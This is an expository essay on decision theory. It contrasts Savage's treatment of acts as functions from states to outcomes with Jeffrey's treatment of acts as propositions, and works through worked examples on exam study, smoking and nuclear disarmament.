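# Treating acts as propositions: decision theory without act–state independence

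## How decision theory describes a choice: acts, states and outcomes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose given what she believes and wants. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed it over the twentieth century around the idea that an agent who is uncertain how things will turn out should weight the value of each possible result by its probability. They agree much less about what an act is. The American statistician Leonard Savage, in his 1954 theory, treated an act as a rule that assigns a result to every way the world might be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in his 1965 theory, treated it as a proposition, which is true or false in the same way as "it rains". In Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, an agent can therefore consider how likely she is to do something and treat her doing it as evidence about the rest of the world.

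### Beliefs and values

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the train is late", unlike a command such as "mind the gap". Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) adopts this view, on which the proposition that it rains tonight is the set of all worlds in which it rains tonight.

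An algebra of propositions is a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not". If "it rains" and "the train is late" belong to it, then so do "it rains and the train is late" and "it does not rain". The agent has opinions only about propositions in the algebra, so a proposition outside it has no probability, not even zero. A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, such as "it rains" and "it does not rain".

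Probability here means degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Savage called this the personalistic view in *Foundations of Statistics* (2nd ed. 1972, first published 1954), and allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different degrees of belief. Each person's probabilities across a partition must still add up to 1, so someone who is 0.3 confident of rain must be 0.7 confident of a dry day.

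Conditional probability is the probability of one proposition on the supposition that another is true. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero.

If a commuter gives rain a probability of 0.3, and rain together with a late train a probability of 0.24, then the probability of a late train given rain is 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.8. In general, the probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A), and both parts of this ratio depend on how probable A is. That dependence is contentious when A is something the agent is about to decide, rather than an event like rain.

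The values of outcomes also need a scale, and money is not a suitable one. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* describes a traveller stranded on a cold night without the one dollar needed for the bus. A stranger offers either a dollar outright or a coin toss that pays $2.02 on heads. The toss is worth slightly more on average, $1.01, but the sensible traveller takes the dollar, since the first dollar pays for the ride home and the second adds very little. Decision theorists therefore use utility, a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. If a dollar is worth 100 units of utility to the traveller and $2.02 is worth 102, the toss is worth only 51 on average. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so a negative utility does not by itself mean that an outcome is bad, but the size of one difference in utility relative to another is meaningful.

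### Savage's model

Savage described a decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the problem. An outcome, which Savage called a "consequence", is anything that may happen to the person. An act is "a function attaching a consequence to each state of the world", which means that it pairs every state with one outcome.

The book's example is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, must be either used in the omelet or wasted.

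| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, a good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

In a decision table, each column is a state, each row is an act, and each cell is the outcome of that act in that state. An act is nothing more than its row, so Savage saw no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same outcome in every state.

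The cook may not know what an act would lead to, even given the state of the egg, because one rotten egg might not spoil the whole omelet. Savage therefore enlarged the set of states to four, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Later choices become part of the acts, so "break it into the bowl" is divided into several acts, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". The states then include everything the person is uncertain about, and the acts include everything she does, including what she would do later.

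Savage assigned probabilities to states and to sets of states, which he called events. Events serve as the propositions in this model, and they form an algebra. "The egg is rotten" is an event, but "I break the egg into the bowl" is not. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) point out in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* that the agent therefore has no degree of belief that she chooses a given act. Textbooks can obscure this because they often simplify the model. Titelbaum, for example, writes acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, while noting that Savage did not.

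The value of an act f is its expected utility:

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states s. For each state, look up the outcome f(s) that the act yields there, take the utility u of that outcome, multiply it by the probability of the state, and add up the results. A rational agent then chooses an act whose total no other available act exceeds. The symbol P(s) carries no mention of f. Every act in the table gets the same weights.

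### A student and an exam

A small example, purely illustrative, shows what hangs on those common weights. A student can study for an exam or skip studying and enjoy herself, and she will either pass or fail. The utilities, which come from Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 3*, are these:

| Act | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 5 | −5 |
| Study | 3 | −7 |

Suppose that she puts the chance of passing at 0.6, whatever she does. Savage's formula then gives

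U(skip) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1

U(study) = 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−7) = −1

and skipping wins. (Adding 7 to every utility, so that none is negative, turns the totals into 8 and 6 and leaves the ranking alone.) Nor does the result depend on the figure of 0.6. If p is the chance of passing, skipping comes to 10p − 5 and studying to 10p − 7, so skipping is ahead by 2 for every value of p.

This is because skipping is better by 2 in both the "pass" and "fail" columns of the table. Decision theorists say that skipping dominates studying, and any theory that applies the same state probabilities to every act will favour an act that dominates. The student argues that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so they should not study. Briggs discusses this argument under the heading "A Fatalist Fallacy".

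Suppose the student more realistically believes that she has a 0.8 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.3 chance if she skips. The values in the table are unchanged, and skipping is still better than studying within each column. But skipping makes her much less likely to end up in the "pass" column, and a calculation that gives that column the same weight for both acts leaves this out. Passing is worth 10 more to her than failing, whichever act she chooses, and studying lowers the value of either outcome by 2. Studying therefore has the higher expected value if it goes with an increase of more than 0.2 in her chance of passing, and she believes the increase is 0.5.

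Savage knew that the formula requires states that do not depend on the acts. The standard defence is that the student has picked the wrong states and should redescribe them. Before asking whether she always can, it helps to distinguish two different relations that "depend" can refer to.

### Probabilistic and causal independence

A state s is probabilistically independent of an act a if P(s | a) = P(s), meaning that supposing the agent performs the act does not change the state's probability. Rain is independent of whether a commuter takes her umbrella, at least if she has no information about the weather that her packing might reveal. Passing is not independent of studying, because the student's probability of passing is 0.8 given studying and 0.3 given not studying.

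A state is causally independent of an act if the act does not influence it. Titelbaum defines this in terms of the agent's beliefs. She is as confident that the state *would* obtain if she performed the act as she is that it obtains. The "would" limits the causal notion to the act's effects, whereas the conditional probabilities used in the probabilistic notion also reflect anything the act is a sign of.

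Two events can be probabilistically dependent even when neither influences the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence that the next toss will be heads, but does not affect it. To put numbers on this, suppose the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The probability of heads on the second toss is 0.75, but it rises to about 0.83 given heads on the first, because that result makes it more likely that the coin is two-headed.

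An act, like that first toss, can be evidence for an outcome without helping to cause it. On the ordinary reading of the exam, studying raises the student's chance of passing by teaching her something. But the exam might instead test only what she absorbed months ago, and students who took to the subject might be both more inclined to study the night before and more likely to pass. Her probabilities could still be 0.8 and 0.3, although studying tonight would be a good sign but wouldn't help her. These two probabilities therefore don't show which explanation is right, and in a real case both may well contribute. In a letter on such cases, later published as Stalnaker (1980), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker pointed out that a probabilistic dependence can have two components, only one of them causal.

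Influence without probabilistic dependence is rarer but possible. Someone faces an unlabelled switch that is equally likely to turn a lamp on or to turn it off, and she has no idea whether the lamp is on now. Flipping the switch certainly affects the lamp. Her probability that the lamp will be lit is one half whether she supposes that she flips it or that she leaves it alone. (On Titelbaum's belief-based version, this lamp counts as causally independent too, since her confidence that it would be lit is also one half. The agent's uncertainty about the direction of the influence cancels it out.)

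The requirement that states be independent of acts is two requirements, and the probabilistic one is awkward to state in Savage's model. It uses the conditional probability P(s | a), which is a ratio with P(a) as its denominator, and the model assigns no probabilities to acts. Briggs therefore finds no good way to represent probabilistic independence within Savage's framework. The modeller has to check for it outside the framework, before drawing up the decision table.

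### Dependent states and acts with probabilities

Jeffrey's theory departs from Savage's in two ways. It allows states to depend on acts by replacing Savage's P(s) with the conditional probability P(s | a). It also places acts in the same algebra as states, where they have probabilities of their own. These changes are separate, and an argument for one may not support the other, though people often discuss them as one because they were introduced together in a single formula.

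An agent can assign probabilities to her acts and still treat the states as independent of them. The commuter might be 0.9 confident that she will take her umbrella and 0.3 confident of rain, and treat the two as independent. Her probability of rain conditional on either act is then also 0.3, so Jeffrey's formula gives the same totals as Savage's.

The opposite combination matters more for what follows. States can depend on acts although acts have no probability, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had a model that works this way. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, sets it out. Instead of one probability measure for the whole table, the agent has a separate measure for each act. In the exam there is one measure for studying, on which passing has probability 0.8, and another for skipping, on which it has probability 0.3:

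U(study) = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−7) = 1

U(skip) = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−5) = −2

The calculation now favors studying, as it should, and it doesn't use the probability that the student will study. The 0.8 is a primitive probability here rather than a ratio of two others, and "study" just labels the probability measure it belongs to. This model is enough for anyone whose only objection to Savage is that states sometimes depend on acts. Spohn thought Fishburn's model was the most natural of those available, and held that no adequate model should contain probabilities for acts.

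Such probabilities can slip in unnoticed, though. Let the student keep 0.8 and 0.3 and also hold, as a single overall opinion about the future, that she has a 0.6 chance of passing. If these all belong to one probability measure, the overall figure has to be an average of the other two, weighted by how likely she is to study. Writing q for that probability,

0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.6,

which makes q equal to 0.6 as well. (That it matches her chance of passing is an accident of the numbers.) Spohn drew the general lesson: whoever refuses to give acts probabilities must also refuse to give an unconditional probability to anything that depends on them probabilistically. The student may say how likely she is to pass if she studies and how likely if she skips. To the plain question "how likely are you to pass?" she has no answer until she has decided.

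Spohn also considered a halfway position as a repair of Jeffrey's theory. Acts are still propositions in the algebra, and the agent has probabilities conditional on them, but the acts themselves have no probabilities. As a result, some propositions no longer have a value, such as "I study or I skip". In Jeffrey's theory, its value is the average of the two acts' values, 1 and −2, weighted by how likely the student is to do each.

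## The case for keeping acts apart from states

The student who concluded that studying was wasted effort had used "pass" and "fail" as the states in her decision table. A defender of Savage's theory says she chose the wrong states, because states should describe what the agent cannot control, and whether she passes is partly up to her. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in any adequate decision table to be independent of the acts.

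One reason to separate acts from states is to keep an agent's wishes from influencing her expectations. The economist Ken Binmore has a rule against such influence, which he calls Aesop's principle. According to Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), the principle is that what a person wants, what she believes and what she thinks she can do should not influence one another. The fox in the fable violates it when he decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Bradley objects that the principle is too strong as it stands, because what someone believes about the weather ought to affect which coat she prefers. The principle is more plausible for preferences among outcomes, but Bradley has doubts even there, since people who want to be rich would not want it if their wealth aroused murderous envy. Savage's remedy would be to include the envy in the description of the outcome,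 so that the agent's beliefs no longer affect how much she wants that outcome.

Independence also lets us infer what a person believes from what she chooses. Someone who would rather win $50 if it rains tomorrow than win $50 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain more likely. Savage made this inference a definition. A person considers one event at least as probable as another if she is at least as willing to stake the better of two outcomes on it. The inference fails if taking the bet affects the event. A student who stands to win $50 by passing may study harder because of the bet, in which case her choice shows little about how likely she thought she was to pass before the bet was offered.

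### Better states for the exam

The repair is to replace "pass" and "fail" with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a proposition saying what outcome each available act would bring about. The student has two acts and two possible results, so there are four of them:

| Act | Pass either way (0.3) | Pass only if she studies (0.5) | Pass only if she skips (0) | Fail either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
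| Skip | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Study | 3 | 3 | −7 | −7 |

The probabilities agree with what she believed before. She would pass if she studied in the first two columns, which add up to 0.8, and she would pass if she skipped in the first and third, which add up to 0.3. Savage's formula, with the same weights for both acts, now gives

U(skip) = 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) + 0 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = −2

U(study) = 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 + 0 × (−7) + 0.2 × (−7) = 1

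and she should study. Skipping no longer dominates, because studying is better by 8 if she would pass only by studying. The fatalist argument has gone, and Savage's formula hasn't changed at all.

This assumes that the 0.8 and 0.3 reflect what studying would do for her. If the exam tested only what she had learned months ago, "pass only if she studies" should have a probability of zero, whatever the conditional probabilities were. David Lewis later used dependency hypotheses as the states in his causal decision theory to handle such cases.

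Savage had done something similar in his omelet example, where he expanded the description of the states to include whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet. He thought it obvious that this solution works "in the greatest generality", though he conceded that a thorough analysis might not be trivial.

Health insurance shows why states that are independent of acts might be hard to specify. People who buy it may take less care of themselves, which economists call moral hazard, so "good health" and "poor health" are not independent of the purchase. Bradley points out that to find independent states one would have to identify all the genetic, environmental and historical factors that link buying insurance to falling ill. Dependency hypotheses such as "she would stay healthy with or without insurance" make this unnecessary, because they pick out whatever combination of factors has that effect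 without anyone having to know what the factors are.

If an act's result is partly a matter of chance, there may also be no fact about what the act would bring about. Bradley suggests, on behalf of Savage's defender, letting the outcomes themselves be lotteries. On one hypothesis, for example, studying would give the student a 0.8 chance of passing and skipping would give her a 0.3 chance. If she were certain of that hypothesis, her table would have a single column. The calculation would still be correct, but all her uncertainty would be inside the outcomes, which is not where it was supposed to be under Savage's division.

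The repair also requires opinions that the student may not have. Let c be her probability that she would pass only if she skipped, perhaps because a night of revision would leave her too tired to think. Her 0.8 and 0.3 then fix the other columns in terms of c:

- pass either way: 0.3 − c
- pass only if she studies: 0.5 + c
- fail either way: 0.2 − c

No probability can be negative, so c can be anything from 0 to 0.2. When c is 0.2, the four columns of the table have probabilities 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. The expected utilities are still −2 and 1, because the value of studying depends only on how likely she is to pass if she studies, and the value of skipping depends only on how likely she is to pass if she skips. Changing c changes only how the two results are correlated, which doesn't affect this choice.

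She could hardly discover c from experience either. If she studies and fails, she does not learn whether she would have passed by skipping. A bet on "pass only if she skips" would be hard to settle, since she cannot sit the exam both ways. This is a problem if the theory is supposed to recover a unique set of probabilities from her preferences, though it does not count against the advice to study.

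### The sure-thing principle

Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, she can be represented as maximising expected utility with a unique probability function over states. The most discussed of these axioms is the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, if two acts have the same outcome whenever some event is false, a preference between them should depend only on what they yield when the event is true. Replacing the shared outcome with a different shared outcome should not change the preference.

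*Decision Theory*, the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, argues that this is reasonable only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Its example is a smoker deciding whether to quit, for whom it would be natural to let the states say how long she lives. Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose that she enjoys smoking if she dies early, but that if she lives long the outcome is equally good either way:

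| Act | Dies early | Lives long |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 2 | 10 |
| Quit | 0 | 10 |

She believes she has a 0.5 chance of a long life if she smokes and a 0.8 chance if she quits. Smoking is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and quitting 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she prefers to quit. If the outcome the two acts share, a long life, were instead so painful that it was worth 0 to her, smoking would be worth 1 and quitting 0, so she would prefer to smoke.

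Her preference has reversed although only the shared outcome changed, which violates the sure-thing principle. Yet her reasoning is sound, because quitting makes a long life more likely and she wants a long life only if it is a good one. If a long life had been equally likely whether she smoked or quit, she would have preferred smoking in both cases and the principle would have held.

Bradley likewise argues that Savage's principle is compelling "only because of the special form that actions take" in Savage's theory, where two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act. Normally, it matters how probable an act makes its good consequences as well as what they are.

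Savage's defender will again ask for better states, such as how the smoker's body would react to smoking. But to know that lifespan is a bad choice of state and bodily reaction a good one, the theorist has to know that the smoker thinks smoking affects how long she lives. If she thought the medical evidence was a hoax, lifespan would be a suitable state. The theory was supposed to derive a person's beliefs from her preferences. According to the encyclopedia entry, it can do so only with states that she already considers independent of her acts, and which states those are depends on what she believes.

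How damaging the circle is depends on what one wants from the theory. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses that Savage meant his theory only for a "small world", a problem limited enough for the agent to think through in advance everything she might learn. She asks herself what she would believe after each possible course of events, finds that her snap judgments clash, and revises them until they are consistent. Savage's axioms apply once she has finished. On this reading, the agent starts with her own beliefs, which can include an opinion about smoking and lifespan, and the theory helps her make them consistent.

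That seems a good answer for someone making her own decision, who can ask herself whether she thinks smoking will affect her lifespan. It is less useful to an economist who can observe only her choices. Savage partly shared the economist's concern. He thought it important that a person's decisions between acts should determine what she prefers, without recourse to "introspective questions".

The defender can instead use dependency hypotheses as states. These specify what would happen if the smoker quit and what would happen if she didn't. Quitting doesn't influence which hypothesis is true, so the theorist can use them without first asking what she believes about tobacco. This avoids the circularity for causal independence, but probabilistic independence may still fail. If the students who gain most from a night's revision are also the most inclined to revise, then a student's decision to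 study is evidence that studying would help her. Dependency hypotheses also make another of Savage's assumptions much harder to accept.

### Every function is an act

Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, whether or not she could perform it. The philosopher John Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption.

Savage's derivation relies on keeping acts apart from states at several points. To rank outcomes, he uses constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. To find out which of two events a person thinks more probable, he compares an act that yields a good outcome if the first event happens and a worse one otherwise with an act that stakes the same outcomes on the second event. He then has to check that her answer would be the same with other prizes. If the theory is to cover every pair of events and every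 prize, all these acts must be available for comparison.

Some of these acts make no sense. *Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that yields "miserable wet stroll" whether or not it rains. Outcomes can't be described vaguely to avoid such cases, because another of Savage's axioms requires an outcome to be equally welcome compared with others whatever the state. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather", and the agent must have preferences about an act that yields this outcome when the weather is cold. Making outcomes more specific creates more of these acts.

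Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, suggests reading a Savage act as a conjunction of conditionals of the form "if the state is S, the outcome will be O". A dependency hypothesis is also a conjunction of conditionals, but its conditionals run from acts to outcomes. Using dependency hypotheses as the states therefore puts outcomes into the descriptions of the states, and many combinations of acts and states become contradictory.

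In the exam example, the outcomes that matter to the student are passing or failing after a free evening, and passing or failing after an evening's work. With four outcomes and four states, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 functions from states to outcomes, and Savage's theorem requires her to rank them all. But each state is compatible with only two of the outcomes. If she would fail either way, for instance, she can fail after a free evening or after working, but she cannot pass. Only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the functions are therefore consistent, and the other 240 pair at least one state with an outcome it rules out. Of the 16, she can choose only two. The other 14 have her study in some states and skip in others, which she cannot do because she doesn't know which state is true.

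The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that such acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry", and that a person can say whether an act would be attractive even if it isn't available. This is a fair defence of the 14 acts, because the student can imagine that someone who knows the truth will tell her whether studying would help, and she can say how much she would like to be in that position. It doesn't seem to work for the other 240, because she can't imagine an outcome such as "pass after a free evening, in a state where I would fail either way".

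Savage also suggested that a consequence is ultimately an experience, and so a state of the person rather than the world. If so, any experience might be combined with any state. Bradley answers that the value of an experience depends on the state. He generally prefers amusement to sadness, but not when a close friend has died. His life insurance example is harder for Savage to handle. The payout has a different value to the insured person if she is dead, so the outcome has to be "payout and dead", which cannot occur in a state where she is alive.

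Even if the agent could rank all 256 functions, her preferences would not settle her probabilities without a further assumption. Bradley shows that one can always give the states equal probabilities and adjust the utilities to compensate. If we replace the student's probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0 and 0.2 with 0.25 each, and multiply the utilities in the four columns by 1.2, 2, 0 and 0.8, skipping still comes to 0.25 × (6 − 10 + 0 − 4) = −2 and studying to 0.25 × (3.6 + 6 + 0 − 5.6) = 1. The same holds for every other act, so we could not tell from her choices which set of probabilities is hers. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. His axioms require the outcomes to be ranked in the same order in every state, but they do not require the differences in utility between them to be the same.

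### One probability measure for each act

Someone who wants to keep acts free of probabilities can use Fishburn's model, which has a separate probability measure for each act. It gave the student the right answer directly from her probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, without dependency hypotheses or acts that she could not perform.

Fishburn's model includes Savage's as a special case, and Spohn spells out the translation. It pairs each state with each outcome and treats each pair as a new outcome. The measure for an act f then assigns the pair (s, f(s)) the probability that Savage gave to the state s, and assigns probability zero to pairs of s with other outcomes. The utility of a pair is the utility of the outcome in it, so the expected utilities do not change. For the student, the measure for studying puts 0.3 on "would pass either way, and passes after working", 0.5 on "would pass only by studying,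 and passes after working", and 0.2 on "would fail either way, and fails after working".

The translation shows how restrictive Savage's model is. Every act gives the states the same probabilities, and the utility of a pair does not depend on the state. In Fishburn's model, the probabilities can differ between acts in any way, and so can the utilities.

Fishburn found that one can also translate in the opposite direction, by taking the states to be all the functions from acts to outcomes. These functions are again dependency hypotheses. Spohn considered this translation unnatural because it relies on subjunctive conditionals, such as "if she were to skip, she would pass". He thought such conditionals were obscure and advised decision theorists to avoid them unless ordinary methods ran into serious trouble.

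The exam gives a more concrete reason for his reluctance. Fishburn's model contains the student's 0.8 and 0.3 but nothing that determines c, the probability that she would pass only if she skipped, so anyone translating it into Savage's terms has to make up a value. Treating the two results as independent gives c = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, but she might have no reason to think they are. Both models recommend the same act, but the Savage version adds an opinion that the recommendation doesn't depend on.

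Besides allowing states to depend on acts, Fishburn's model removes a restriction on utilities. Savage gives utilities to outcomes but not to states. One might think this harmless, since the agent can do nothing about the states. Spohn shows that it is harmless only in a special case. If the utility of having outcome f(s) in state s is a sum, v(s) + w(f(s)), then the expected utility of the act is

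Σ P(s) · v(s) + Σ P(s) · w(f(s)).

The first term is the same for every act, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But utilities often do not add up like this. A person may value an insurance payout more when she is ill, because she has to pay for things she used to do for herself. Savage knew about both restrictions. Spohn quotes him asking whether a theory can or should assume that acts never affect events and that events never affect how well off a person is.

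Fishburn's model, like Savage's, is limited in that it gives an act no value apart from its outcomes. The student's dislike of studying counts only because the outcomes are "pass after working" and "fail after working", so studying appears both as an act and as part of its outcomes. Spohn was surprised that almost nobody worried about this and said only Jeffrey's theory could deal with it.

The main difficulty with Fishburn's model is deriving it from preferences. Savage can vary the prizes that a person receives in each state while her probabilities for the states stay fixed. In Fishburn's model, "study" and "study, with $50 for passing" are different acts, and each has its own probability measure. Nothing in the model links the two measures, so the student's attitude to one act reveals little about the other. Spohn compared deriving a utility function and a single probability measure from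 preferences to pulling a rabbit out of a hat. Fishburn's model requires a whole family of measures, which would be much harder to derive.

Balch and Fishburn did derive an agent's probabilities given her acts from her preferences, but only by making what Spohn considers a very strong assumption, that there are "extraneous" probabilities. These come from outside the agent's problem, like the known chances of a lottery wheel. In the exam example, suppose that a wheel gives the student "pass after working" with chance r and "fail after working" otherwise. Its expected utility is 3r − 7(1 − r), which equals the value of studying, 1, when r is 0.8. If she is indifferent between studying and the wheel when r is 0.8, she must think that she has a 0.8 chance of passing if she studies. In a review of the field, Fishburn lists several other theories that use extraneous probabilities, including one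 by Anscombe and Aumann from 1963.

Spohn objects that this method assumes much of what it sets out to derive. Only the agent's own probabilities affect her decisions, so the method works only if her degree of belief about the wheel matches its actual chances. But Binmore points out that a roulette player who feels lucky may bet consistently and still reveal probabilities that differ from the wheel's known chances.

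### Acts defined on only some states

Luce and Krantz wanted states that could depend on acts, as in Fishburn's model, and a theorem that derived the agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences alone. They proved such a theorem, but Spohn argues that it achieves something different from what they intended.

Their idea was to let an act be a function on only some of the states. Someone who takes the plane cannot have a car crash on the way, so the act of flying needs no outcome for states in which she crashes her car. If A is the set of states on which an act f is defined, its expected utility is

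U(f) = Σ P(s | A) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states in A. The probabilities are now conditional on A, so different acts can give the states different weights.

Spohn takes the states compatible with an act to be exactly those in which the agent performs it. The set of these states, A, is then the proposition that she performs the act. Luce and Krantz's model gives A a probability, and so reintroduces probabilities for acts. Spohn rejects such probabilities because he holds that they play no part in deciding. Even if A is something else, acts still get probabilities if the states include events that depend on her acts, since the unconditional probabilities of those events would determine them.

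He therefore proposed a different interpretation. A function defined only on A represents an ordinary act, considered on the supposition that the agent has learned that A is true. A traveller might rank "drive" and "drive, supposing that I have learned that the roads are icy". This interpretation makes sense of the formula, but the formula then gives the calculation that Savage's agent would make after learning A, and the states must still be independent of her acts. The theorem also still relies on acts that perhaps nobody can perform. Luce and Krantz assume that for any two acts defined on non-overlapping sets of states, there is another act that combines them.

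In their model, utility attaches to combinations of a state and an outcome, so money can be worth more in illness than in health. Combinations that could not occur under any act need no utility. Letting utility depend on the state removes one of Savage's two restrictions but keeps the other, that states are independent of acts. Of the models Spohn compared, only Fishburn's lifts this second restriction without assigning probabilities to acts.

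Spohn thought it mattered little that Fishburn's model was so hard to derive from preferences. He argued that probability and utility are theoretical concepts, and that most philosophers of science accept that such concepts can be meaningful without being defined in observable terms. Deriving them from preferences is a way of testing a decision theory, and a theory can be good before anyone knows how to test it fully. A defender of Savage could use the same argument against the charge of circularity, since it would no longer matter that some beliefs have to be known in advance. But the derivation is the chief advantage of Savage's model over Fishburn's, so anyone who can do without it has little reason left to insist that states be independent of acts.

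## Jeffrey's case for treating acts as propositions

Jeffrey's best-known example of a bad dominance argument concerns nuclear disarmament. A country must choose whether to arm or disarm, and what follows will be either war or peace. War is less destructive without nuclear weapons, and peace is safer without them, so it seems that the country should disarm. *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey's 1965 book, has a section on this kind of reasoning entitled "Dominance, and a Fallacy". Some invented utilities show what is wrong with it:

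| Act | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −90 | 10 |

Disarming is better by 10 in both columns, but peace is better than war by 100 in both rows. Suppose nuclear weapons deter attack, so the chance of war is 0.1 if the country arms and 0.4 if it disarms. The expected utility of arming is then 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and that of disarming is 0.4 × (−90) + 0.6 × 10 = −30. With these utilities, disarming is the better choice only if it raises the chance of war by less than 0.1.

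The argument lacks a premise. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post about the book, quotes Jeffrey as writing that the dominant act is better if the probabilities of war and peace are "the same, no matter which act is performed". A supporter of disarmament might well accept that premise. She could argue that nuclear weapons make accidental war more likely by about as much as they make deliberate attacks less likely. Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether she is right. *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* (Hájek 2004) quotes the book's first page, where Jeffrey says that his probabilities and desirabilities "reflect the agent's actual beliefs and preferences", whether or not anything justifies them. Two people could therefore agree on every utility in the table and still rationally disagree about disarming.

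Savage's defender would replace "war" and "peace" with states such as "the rival attacks only if we are unarmed". Jeffrey kept war and peace as the states and weighted them by their probabilities given each act. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey wanted to deal with states that depend on acts without using causal concepts. The defender's states are dependency hypotheses, which are causal, whereas P(war | disarm) is just a ratio of two of the agent's degrees of belief.

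### The same objects for belief and desire

In Savage's theory, people have beliefs about events and desires about outcomes. Jeffrey held that beliefs and desires are both about propositions. A commuter can give rain a probability of 0.3 and also hope that it stays dry. The same goes for acts. A student can find the proposition "I study tonight" more or less likely and more or less welcome.

Jeffrey restated the theory in a later chapter, *Decision*, where a choice is a decision to make some proposition true. He pointed out that a person can prefer a sunny day to a rainy one even though she knows she cannot affect the weather. An act differs from a proposition about the weather only in that the agent can make it true if she pleases. This leaves open how she knows which propositions she can make true.

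The chapter starts from the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. They represented an option as a probability distribution over states, and gave each state the same utility whichever option the agent chose. This doesn't seem to fit someone who would rather earn $1,000 than steal it, if the only states are "she gets $1,000" and "she gets nothing". Jeffrey's solution was to split each state in two, according to whether she works or steals. The distribution for each option then gives probability zero to every state in which she chooses the other.

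Once the states include what the agent does, the act of working is a proposition, namely the set of states in which she works. In Fishburn's model, the probability measures for different acts were unrelated. Jeffrey's agent instead has a single measure and gets the measure for each act by conditioning on that act, which she can do only if the act has a probability.

### Total value divided by probability

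A proposition can usually be true in many ways, some better than others. Its desirability is the average value of these ways, weighted by how likely they are.

To calculate it, suppose first that there are finitely many possible worlds, and multiply the utility of each world by its probability. The total value of a proposition X, written T(X), is the sum of these products over all the worlds in which X is true. The desirability of X is

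Des(X) = T(X) / P(X), provided P(X) is not zero.

Desirability is like density, with total value in place of mass and probability in place of volume. Joining two lumps of metal adds their masses and volumes, but the density of the result is between the two original densities.

In the exam example, suppose the student is equally likely to study or skip. Her chance of passing is still 0.8 if she studies and 0.3 if she skips.

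| Possibility | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.40 | 3 | 1.20 |
| Study and fail | 0.10 | −7 | −0.70 |
| Skip and pass | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Skip and fail | 0.35 | −5 | −1.75 |

The total value of studying is 1.20 − 0.70 = 0.5 and its probability is 0.5, so its desirability is 1. Skipping has a total value of −1 and a probability of 0.5, so its desirability is −2.

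Jeffrey's formula follows from the fact that total value adds up. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be any partition. If X is true, then exactly one of the propositions "X and E₁", "X and E₂" and so on is true, so their total values add up to that of X:

T(X) = Σ T(X and Eᵢ) = Σ P(X and Eᵢ) · Des(X and Eᵢ).

The second step just uses the definition of desirability, and we can leave out any Eᵢ that has no chance of being true together with X. Dividing both sides by P(X) gives

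Des(X) = Σ P(Eᵢ | X) · Des(X and Eᵢ).

With "pass" and "fail" as the partition, this is the same calculation as in Fishburn's model. It again gives 1 for studying and −2 for skipping, and the student doesn't need dependency hypotheses.

Jeffrey's theory also doesn't require a person to rank combinations that could never occur. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that other theories form new prospects by attaching outcomes to states, for example fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't determine the weather, so to rank this gamble a person has to imagine that the world works differently. Jeffrey's theory instead combines propositions with "or". Someone who considers "it is fine tomorrow or it snows tomorrow" can keep her actual opinions about how likely each is and what causes it. Broome reports that Jeffrey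 saw this as the theory's main advantage.

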